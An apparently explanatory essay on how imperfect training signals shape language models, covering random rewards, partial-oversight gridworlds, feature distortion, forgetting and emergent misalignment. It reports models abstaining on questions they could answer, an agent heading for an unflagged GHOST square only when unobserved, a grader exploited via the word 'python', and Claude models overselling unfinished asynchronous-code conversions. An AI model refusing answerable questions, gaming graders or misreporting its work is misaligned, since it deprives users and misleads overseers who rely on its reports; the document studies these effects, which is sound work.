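The outcome can differ if she supplies labels anyway. According to the essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a model that imitates a person who knows more than it does learns to sound certain about things it must guess. If the model knows more, it learns to set its knowledge aside and decide as the person would. Goldberg similarly argues that models trained on another model's answers may learn to abstain on questions they could have answered.

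*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) measured this effect. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat to say "I don't know" to some TriviaQA questions, choosing them according to what Llama, Mistral or Baichuan, two other models, didn't reliably know. They counted Llama as knowing an answer only if it had been right in all ten samples before training. The percentages are shares of all test questions:

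| Model whose knowledge set the labels | Llama answered correctly | Llama refused despite knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.6% | 19.2% |
| Mistral | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Baichuan | 8.9% | 36.4% |

Labels based on another model's knowledge made Llama answer "I don't know" to more questions that it could have answered correctly. Part of the increase may come from the high number of "I don't know" labels in the Mistral and Baichuan sets.

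Such mismatches are probably common when one model supervises another. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They measured the overlap between models from different families by dividing the number of facts both models knew by the number at least one knew, and did the same for unknown facts. The overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts, largely because most facts were unknown to every model, but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. If two models knew equally many facts, the known-fact overlaps would mean that each reliably knew between about 28% and 76% of what the other knew. The rest would be facts that a student knows and its supervisor doesn't, or knows only unreliably.

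## Rewards that say nothing about correctness

If the Python reviewer tosses a coin for each Rust program or approves them all, her rewards don't depend on which programs work. Random rewards can still change a model a great deal, sometimes for the better. When she approves every program, other pressures can determine what the model learns.

### A 21-point gain from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so the gain from random rewards was almost three-quarters as large.

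Qwen2.5-Math models often work through a problem by writing code without running it, and the training also raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. If this habit helps the model, using it more often could raise the score without teaching the model any new mathematics.

Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and that the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a math competition newer than the model. They consider the cause an open question. A random reward has an expected gradient of zero before clipping, so any steady improvement must come from something else.

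### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping, which they argue favors behavior that is already likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a clipping limit of 20%. If a token starts with a probability of 0.5, clipping has no effect while the probability stays between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it up and down equally. Above 0.6, clipping cancels further pushes up but not pushes down, so the average push is down. Below 0.4, the average push is up. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can cancel pushes down but never pushes up. Over many batches, this would make likely tokens more likely.

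*Exploration vs Exploitation* tested this by training the same Qwen model on random rewards with and without clipping. The model's score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the paper estimates that the random signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That last comparison is not conclusive by itself. The random signal adds up in proportion to the square root of the number of updates, while a steady push adds up in proportion to the number itself, so a steady push one-seventeenth as large would overtake the random signal after about 290 updates. The runs without clipping are better evidence, because the gains appeared even though clipping, the supposed cause, was absent.

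### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen was trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6%, while the figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem exactly, and Qwen correctly answered only 2%.

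If a model has stored the answers, random rewards could raise its score by making it recall them more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which training on such rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

To remove the influence of memory, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while inverted rewards, which favored wrong answers, quickly ruined its performance. These results fit the contamination account, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in ways other than being new. One has the answer 6490.42220471333, and a habit that helps with competition problems might do little for long decimals.

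A low starting score may also account for part of the gain. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model did much worse on MATH-500 when prompted in the official chat format, which its pretraining had not included. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to the score it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results, and their list of discrepancies includes *Spurious Rewards*.

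However, contamination alone does not predict which models improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* found no similar gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may have seen the same problems. It did find one for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers. Memorization could still have contributed to the Llama gain, since the paper notes signs of contamination in both the original Llama and the stronger model.

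### The strength of the starting model

*Exploration vs Exploitation* suggests that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose c of the G answers in a group are correct. The paper adds up how far the rewards of the correct answers exceed the group's average, and compares this total under correct and coin-flip rewards. The expected loss from using coin flips is

c(G − c)/G

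For a group of 16, the loss is 4 if 8 answers are correct and 1.75 if 14 are.

With correct rewards, the correct answers' total advantage is also c(G − c)/G, so coin-flip rewards on average remove all of it, however strong the model is. The loss is also 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 answers are correct. A strong model has less signal to lose and less noise in its updates, so the formula can explain why its score fluctuates less, but not why the score would rise.

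Stronger and weaker models behaved differently in the paper's experiments. When trained on past AIME problems, which are harder than those in the original training set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated with little improvement. The scores of the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, rose steadily early in training.

### Identical answers and rewards, different learners

A stronger model might benefit from random rewards because it writes better answers, some of which the rewards happen to reinforce, or because it responds differently to training on the same answers. Mao and colleagues separated these possibilities using two checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. One came from the end of pretraining, and the other from 5 billion tokens later, during midtraining on a more selective mixture of text.

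Each checkpoint wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers. Within each set, the two learners received exactly the same answers and the same random rewards. The table shows the results of 16 runs per row, each with 500 updates:

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, in points | Final accuracy of the best run |
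|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Midtraining | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Midtraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Midtraining checkpoint | Midtraining | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more on average than the other checkpoint from either set of answers, so better answers can't fully explain its advantage. Better answers do seem to help, since both checkpoints gained more from the ones the midtraining checkpoint wrote.

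The best runs give a very different impression from the means. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 of the roughly 72 points that all 16 runs gained together, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The gains in the last row were spread across more runs, and leaving out the best one lowers the mean only from 13.7 to about 11.7 points. A supervisor who has to assign rewards by coin toss also lacks the correct answers needed to identify the best run.

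A low starting score can also make the mean misleading. Accuracy that starts at 13.5% can fall by at most 13.5 points but can rise by 86.5, so random changes could raise the average across runs even if training doesn't favor correct answers. But this asymmetry doesn't explain the difference between the checkpoints, because the pretraining checkpoint started even lower and gained less.

The benefit was also unstable over the rest of midtraining. Mao and colleagues took twelve midtraining checkpoints and trained each with random rewards on its own newly generated answers. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Even the largest gain came mostly from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Correct rewards were far more dependable, raising even the end-of-pretraining checkpoint by 79.5 points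 on average.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the work. A midtraining checkpoint that started at 20.5% on real problems reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the best run must have drawn on something the model could already do. They acknowledge that the change could be superficial, such as a better way of choosing the next token.

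These results mean that if the reviewer assigns rewards for Rust code by coin toss, training might bring out skill the model already has, do almost nothing, or make its code worse. She could not tell from the rewards which had happened.

### Competing pressure

Unlike a coin toss, other rewards that ignore correctness favor some kinds of answers. A *competing pressure* is a training signal for something other than correctness, such as speed, helpfulness or looking successful. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which a faulty grader also accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. When a grader with a similar fault accepted wrong answers only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit the fault.

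Constant approval can make even a weak competing pressure decisive. Suppose the reviewer approves every Rust program, while a test suite decides which Python programs pass. Approval or a pass earns 1, and a failure earns 0. To discourage long programs, the developers also subtract 0.0001 from the reward for each line. For groups of four programs, GRPO gives these advantages:

| Lines in the program | Advantage in Rust, all approved | Advantage in Python |
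|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.34 | +1.01 (passes) |
| 40 | +0.45 | −1.00 (fails) |
| 60 | −0.45 | −1.00 (fails) |
| 80 | −1.34 | +0.99 (passes) |

In Python, the length penalty barely matters because passing the tests is worth so much more. In Rust, the rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO scales that difference up when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same Rust advantages, apart from the effect of any small constant in the denominator. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out this division, would push only slightly toward shorter Rust code, but no reward for correctness would oppose that push.

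Whether the Rust code gets worse depends on how the model shortens it. Cutting repetition might improve the code, but cutting error handling makes it worse, even though the reviewer never preferred a broken program to a working one. Training on the Python tests could limit the damage if it teaches the model to handle errors in both languages.

### A gridworld with partial oversight

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) built a small environment in which the competing pressure is speed. A neural network moves an agent around a five-by-five grid. Two randomly placed squares are called DIAMOND and GHOST, and the researchers want the agent to reach DIAMOND. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square, or after 32 steps.

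Each of these two squares may have an oversight flag, which the network can see. At 10% oversight, each square independently has a 10% chance of getting a flag. If the agent reaches a flagged square, the supervisor knows which square it was. Otherwise, the supervisor knows only that the agent reached one of them. The researchers' "naive" training method gives these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward in training | True value |
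|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, with or without a flag | +1 | +1 |
| GHOST with a flag | −1 | −1 |
| GHOST without a flag | +1 | −1 |
| Neither square | 0 | 0 |

When GHOST has no flag, the GHOST and DIAMOND squares both give a reward of +1, so the reward does not show which is better. The preference between them comes from discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. At a discount factor of 0.97, a reward of +1 that arrives after n steps is worth 0.97ⁿ. An unflagged GHOST two steps away is worth 0.94, while a DIAMOND six steps away is worth 0.83.

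Cloud and colleagues define the true score with a discount factor of 0.97, "to reward shorter paths", and don't list a separate factor for training. But they describe going to a nearer, unflagged GHOST as approximately optimal under the naive reward. That is true only if training also discounts rewards, since GHOST and DIAMOND would otherwise both be worth exactly 1. The 32-step limit penalizes wandering, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer the nearer square. No two squares on the grid are more than eight steps apart, so an agent that heads straight for DIAMOND always arrives in time.

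By the end of training, the agent avoids a flagged GHOST but heads for an unflagged one if it is nearer than DIAMOND. If the agent, GHOST and DIAMOND all start in different places, GHOST is nearer in about 42% of random layouts. At 10% oversight, an agent that followed this rule exactly would head for GHOST in about 38% of episodes.

This is selective misbehavior. It is also a simple case of supervisor modeling, because the network uses the flag to choose where the agent goes. The flag was part of the network's input, so the network did not have to work out what the supervisor could detect. It also had no pretrained prior and learned only from this environment.

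### Why the true score rises and then falls

Under naive training, the agent's true score rises at first and later falls. The early rise partly reflects learning to reach the squares at all. The average rewards suggest why the agent might also favor DIAMOND before it learns to use the flags. At 10% oversight, GHOST gives an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while DIAMOND always gives 1. DIAMOND can be at most seven steps farther away than GHOST on this grid, and those steps would reduce its relative value to 0.97⁷, or about 0.81, which is still more than 0.8. An agent that ignored the flags would therefore always do best to choose DIAMOND.

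Once the network learns to use the flags, this reason no longer applies. An unflagged GHOST gives the full reward of +1, so the agent can avoid the penalty and still take the shorter path. It gets more reward in training, but its true score falls.

This calculation doesn't explain the results at 1% oversight. The average reward for GHOST is then 0.98, too high to justify even one extra step to reach DIAMOND, but later reruns still found a rise and fall. The rare penalties may have discouraged the agent from approaching any GHOST until the network learned to treat flagged and unflagged ones differently.

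Stopping training near the peak is a simple remedy. A developer can set aside some supervised episodes, test the policy on them at intervals and keep the version that scores best. In the reruns at 1% oversight, with eight runs per method, early stopping brought naive training close to the method Cloud and colleagues proposed. The harm in this environment therefore depends on how long training continues as well as on the reward. But the set-aside episodes have to resemble the unsupervised ones. If every set-aside episode shows a flag on GHOST, an agent that avoids only flagged GHOSTs will pass every test.

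Cloud and colleagues' method, gradient routing, changes which weights an episode can update. The network has one module for DIAMOND and another for GHOST. When the agent reaches a flagged square, training updates only the module for that square and teaches the network to rely on that module. After training, the researchers switch off the GHOST module. At 5% oversight, gradient routing did about as well as the naive method and a data-filtering method did with six times as much oversight.

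The data-filtering method dropped every episode that ended on an unflagged square, which removed the misleading +1. Below 40% oversight, the agent still failed to learn to go straight to DIAMOND, even after long training. The researchers also tried keeping a random share of episodes equal to the oversight level and using the true reward for all of them, including those that ended on unflagged squares. With this data, the agent eventually learned to go to DIAMOND in nearly every case. Which episodes had correct labels therefore mattered more than how many did, because the agent's own choice of square helped determine whether the supervisor could label an episode.

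### Overselling in deployed models

Evidence about deployed models is more realistic but harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot see the rewards. In the April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer Anthropic's newest models. He found that the models often skipped parts of large tasks that a program could not easily check, reported that they had finished, and played down problems. They seemed to barely try on tasks that were very hard to check, such as conceptual writing.

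In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

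He expects that overselling comes mainly from poor incentives in reinforcement learning, which result from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. He expects the lack of effort on very hard-to-check tasks to have "partly separate causes" but does not specify them. He also guesses that training may have rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious, and that a length penalty or the risk of running out of space may have encouraged them to stop early.

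These are one researcher's observations, not a controlled experiment. Greenblatt often ran the models unsupervised for long periods on unusually difficult tasks, and he warns that typical use would show fewer problems. He also finds it hard to tell in many cases whether a model could have done better. Ignorance probably does not explain the cases in which the model, when asked, immediately admitted that it had not finished.

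Overselling could result from miscorrection or missing correction. It would be miscorrection if graders scored polished reports that hid a gap higher than honest reports that admitted it. This is closest to the cause Greenblatt proposes. If graders didn't notice the gap and scored both reports equally, correction would be missing, and a competing pressure such as a length penalty could have favored stopping early. In the asynchronous-code case, a grader that relied only on the existing tests would have given the unfinished work full marks.

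The models' lack of effort on tasks that are very hard to check looks more like a result of missing correction. Developers may have trained the models on few such tasks because they couldn't grade them reliably. The models' behavior would then come mostly from pretraining and from training on other tasks. But if graders scored conceptual essays and preferred fluent ones to careful ones, the cause would again be miscorrection.

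The developers' training records could help separate these explanations. An expert could take a sample of hard-to-check tasks and compare the rewards for careful and careless answers of similar length. Equal rewards would suggest missing correction, and higher rewards for the careless answers would suggest miscorrection. If the records contained hardly any such tasks, the behavior must have come from training on something else.

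## When fitting checked inputs makes unchecked behavior worse

A length penalty on Rust programs can directly make a model's Rust worse. Its Rust can also get worse when training contains no Rust and every Python label is correct, much as StarCoder's Ruby score collapsed after extra training on Python. The model uses the same weights for both languages, so fitting the Python labels also changes its Rust, and training doesn't check whether that change makes the Rust worse.

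### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied this problem in a network with two layers. The first layer, a matrix B, turns an input x into a short list of features, Bx. The second layer, a list of output weights v, combines the features into a single number:

f(x) = vᵀBx

Let X hold the training inputs, one per row, and let Y hold their labels. With squared loss, the gradient for the first layer is

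∇L(B) = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0. The gradient multiplied by u is therefore also 0, so training never changes Bu, the features of an input in that direction. But the output weights v multiply the features of every input, so a change in v that suits the training inputs affects all the others too. Training thus changes the features of some inputs and leaves others as they were after pretraining, even though the same output weights have to work for both. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

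A small example shows how this can cause drift. Suppose a model has two input directions and one feature. Its first layer is then a pair of numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and its output weight v is 1. It initially outputs 0.6 in the first direction and 0.8 in the second. The correct outputs for a new task are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second output is already right. Training covers only the first direction.

The first output is v times b₁, the first feature number. Training can raise it through either factor, and it raises both. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, v grows at a rate proportional to b₁, and b₁ grows at the same rate times v. This keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value:

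v² − b₁² = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

Training stops when vb₁ = 1.2. Solving the two equations gives v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 0.96. The second feature number is still 0.8, so the second output has moved from a correct 0.8 to 0.8 × 1.25, or about 1.0. Every label was right, and the model got worse on the input without one. (The kernel formula for a linearized model gives nearly the same answer, 1.01.)

Training could have fitted the same label in other ways:

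| What training can change | Output weight | First feature | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 1.25 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Output weight only | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Features only | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Which layers are best to train depends on the correct second output, which training never uses. If that output is 0.8, only training the features alone avoids drift, and training the output weight alone causes the largest error. If the new task had doubled both correct outputs, to 1.2 and 1.6, training the output weight alone would get both right. Training both layers would improve the second output, but only to 1.0.

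### The theorem and the image tests

The theorem that Kumar and colleagues prove is about cases like the second one, where pretraining has already found nearly the right features and training mainly has to find the output weights. It has four further conditions:

- The training inputs leave many directions uncovered. They span m of the d input dimensions, with m < d − k, where k is the number of features.
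- The test inputs include directions outside that span.
- No combination of the pretrained features depends on the covered directions alone.
- The output weights start at zero or at random, as they do when a developer attaches a new output layer.

Under these conditions, the error of full fine-tuning on the test inputs stays above a fixed bound throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The bound grows with the mismatch between the starting output weights v₀ and the correct ones v*, measured by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|. The bound shrinks as the pretrained features get less accurate. If they are inaccurate enough, it drops below zero and no longer constrains the error.

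The proof relies on the output layer v and the feature layer B changing together in the example. Features in the uncovered directions never change, so good outputs there require v to come close to v*. By the time v has moved that far, the features of the training inputs have changed too, and the outputs on those inputs are wrong. Training only the output layer avoids this problem. With perfect features, this method has zero error outside the training span.

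Kumar and colleagues trained image classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten sets of images that differed from the training images. In one case, they trained the classifier on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings.

| What training changed | Average accuracy on images like the training ones | Average accuracy on different images |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
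| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Compared with training the output layer alone, training all layers was about 2 points better on familiar images and 7 points worse on unfamiliar ones. Three of the ten tests on unfamiliar images account for most of the 7 points. Training all layers did better on the two tests whose designers had tried to replicate the original data. Training the output layer first and then all layers gave the best averages on both kinds of images. The theory predicts this because the output weights are already close to good values when training of all layers begins, so the features need to change very little.

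The distortion was milder than the theory predicted. On a dataset of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features of images like those used in training by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of other images by 0.0167. In the linear model, features outside the span of the training data do not move at all.

The 7-point gap compares two ways of training, not a trained model with its starting model, so it doesn't measure drift. These classifiers had no useful output layer for the task before training, but developers of language models usually keep the output layer from pretraining, which makes a large mismatch φ less likely. Language models are closer to the example with 0.6 and 0.8, where the output weight was already right for the second input and training on the first input made it wrong.

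### Forgetting and KL divergence

When training on a new task destroys an ability the model already had, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*. It is a form of drift, and developers would like to predict it without testing every old ability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a measurement that uses only prompts from the new task:

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

This is the average KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π on those prompts.

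The first experiment used a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The network was then fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit accepted as the answer for an even digit, and tested for how much it had forgotten about clothing. Some versions learned by reinforcement learning and others from labels that were correct but otherwise arbitrary. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and measures of change in the network's internal activity 52% to 55%.

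The R² of 0.96 is for this small network. For language models with 3 billion parameters, trained on math, science questions or tool use, the R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates and acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a large change on the new task would damage old abilities.

The paper's best evidence that KL divergence does more than correlate with forgetting comes from changing it deliberately. The digit task made it possible to calculate which correct labels would move the network least from its starting probabilities. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had caused less than supervised training on arbitrary labels.

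An invented example shows why the two methods usually differ. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.7, the other four even digits 0.025 each, and the odd digits 0.2 in total. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and rewards the even ones, which tends to scale up all the even digits together. The resulting distribution has a divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) of −log 0.8, or 0.22. A supervised label of "0" is just as correct about evenness, but learning to answer "0" every time gives −log 0.025, or 3.7. (This is the reverse of the divergence that predicted forgetting best, but it did nearly as well in the digit experiment, with an R² of 0.93.)

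Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that training a model on its own answers protects its other abilities. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions with a larger Llama model's answers as demonstrations, its MMLU score rose by 11.1 points, but its average score on other tasks fell by 38.5. GRPO, which trains the model on its own answers, raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain the protection. Supervised training on answers sampled once from the starting model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but there was little or none when the model wrote fresh answers before each pass through the data.

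However, Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Some of their results contradict the rule. A small Qwen model trained on its own MMLU answers had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a small Llama model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles had a divergence of 70.6 and lost none. KL divergence may therefore be a useful warning of forgetting when a developer compares runs on one task, but a poor guide across tasks. It also measures only how far the model moved, and that movement might have improved an old ability.

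### Emergent misalignment

The training answers in the studies of forgetting were correct, but bad answers can also do damage well outside their own subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) recount in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, they suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions and expressed racist and sexist views. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The training labels are miscorrections, and their effect transfers to inputs that training never included.

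In the usual test, a model answers eight open questions many times. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Training on flawed code does not require a model to be harmful about anything else, so the model could have learned only to write flawed code. Kaczér and colleagues report a possible explanation from Soligo and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), which found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment on one topic and is a more stable solution.

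A model with two weights shows how fitting checked inputs can make unchecked behavior worse. The weight g affects advice on every topic, m affects only medical advice, and both start at 0. Suppose the model gives bad medical advice once 2g + m reaches 1, and the harm in its other advice is 2g. The narrow solution, which changes only medical advice, is g = 0 and m = 1, at a distance of 1 from the start. Gradient descent instead finds g = 0.4 and m = 0.2, at a distance of about 0.45, because g has twice the effect of m on medical advice. The harm in other advice rises to 0.8, although no training example required it.

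A model learns the narrow solution only if something in training keeps g small. Soligo and colleagues did this with a KL penalty, which worked while it was applied. After a little more training without the penalty, the misalignment became broad again.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning rate schedule while fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice, but found none. Runs that fitted the training data equally well differed by only about 2 to 5 points out of 100 on the larger test sets. This fits the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, although they tried the schedules on only one model and one dataset.

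Forgetting may also contribute. Language models behave erratically before safety training, and fine-tuning may erase some of what that training taught. As evidence, Kaczér and colleagues note that harmless training data can also cause emergent misalignment, though much less of it.

### Which questions bring out bad answers

The misalignment is uneven, and a model's internal activations before the narrow training partly predict where it will appear. Zhang and colleagues recorded these activations with only the test question as input, before the model had seen any of the bad data. A regression on the activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were after training.

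In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a simpler predictor, the distance between a prompt's activations and the average activations for the bad dataset's prompts. They measured this distance for 822 test prompts and found that the trained models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before the training. They averaged the scores of up to 20 neighboring prompts and reported each model's best-performing layer, so the correlation would probably be weaker for single prompts at a layer chosen in advance.

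The pattern agrees with the kernel account, in which an update mostly affects inputs near the training data. It counts against the idea that the model simply adopts an evil character. Li and colleagues took models that had not been trained on the bad dataset and instructed them to be evil. The models' answers were more harmful on average, but the harm had almost no consistent relation to the input's distance from that dataset.

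Adding a random token to the end of a question could considerably change how harmful the answers were, and distance hardly predicted those changes. A direction that the researchers fitted to earlier scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

### How robust the effect is

Several 2026 papers show that the size of the effect depends on details unrelated to how harmful the training data is. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as programming tasks rather than requests for advice, it produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. The distance account would predict this, because the test questions resemble requests for advice.

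*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even during the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. The paper did reproduce emergent misalignment, but most of the evidence for a quick and lasting cure disappeared.

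Fine-tuning on harmless data can produce rates of misaligned answers similar to those from malicious data. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes models fine-tuned on two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment with insecure code. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted chemistry answers from a public question site, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

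A single rate of misbehavior can also hide which behaviors have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behavior across eight models and 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in quite different ways. A model that has lost ability can also score as misaligned on the usual tests.

These results do not overturn the basic finding, which many groups have reproduced in many models. But they show that a rate of 4% or 5% on eight questions is poor evidence about what a model learned. To attribute the behavior to the bad content, a researcher needs a comparison run on harmless data with the same format and answer length.

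### Good behavior also spreads

The same kind of transfer can also improve unchecked behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risk. They trained a baseline model on the ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation. The model trained on the mixed data did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built the training data around, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for multiple tests, it was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on 3.

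Another version limited the 5% to conversations about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Conversations about health don't cover software tests, so the effect of training transferred to a considerably different kind of task.

The improvement in the main experiment depended on what the reward favored. To test whether the conversations would help whatever the reward, the researchers kept them the same but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, while rewarding the traits had improved seven.

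The error bars in this work cover variation between test samples, not between training runs. The evidence that the good behavior lasts is also weaker. After further training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the beneficial training. But that model had not gone through this stage of reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in general might make behavior harder to change.

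### Seven remedies

A developer may want a model to learn the intended lesson from a dataset without the side effects. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) compares seven ways to do this in two experiments, each with a small amount of extra data showing good behavior.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to give bad medical advice, and the goal was to keep its other answers good. The extra data consisted of about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In the second, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training prompts, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at math, but it also started confirming wrong answers that it could have corrected, including some about capital cities and medicine. Every label was right, but agreeing with the user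 fitted the confirmation prompts as well as checking the answer did. The extra data in this experiment consisted of examples of the model correcting users about capital cities.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | Adds the good examples to the training data | Little protection, unless they count so heavily that the main task suffers |
| KL penalty | Penalizes changes to the model's output probabilities on the good examples | Among the best in both experiments |
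| Representation constraint | Penalizes changes to its internal activity on them | Promising in the math experiment |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each update that would change the loss on them | Best in the math experiment |
| Direct preference optimization | Trains on pairs of good and bad answers | Among the best in the medical experiment |
| Safe LoRA | Adjusts the weight changes to fit those from earlier safety training | Weak |
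| O-LoRA | Keeps the weight changes for the two kinds of data perpendicular | Weak |

The KL penalty did best overall, although no method removed the trade-off between learning the task and avoiding side effects. Results in the math experiment varied widely across six training runs, so gradient projection's lead there is uncertain.

In reinforcement learning, developers usually penalize a model for departing from its original behavior on the training prompts. Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on fine-tuning data. It prevented emergent misalignment, but it also hindered learning when a harmless arithmetic task required unfamiliar behavior, because it resisted the change needed to match the labels. A penalty computed on separate prompts lets the model's behavior on the task change while limiting changes to its behavior on those prompts.

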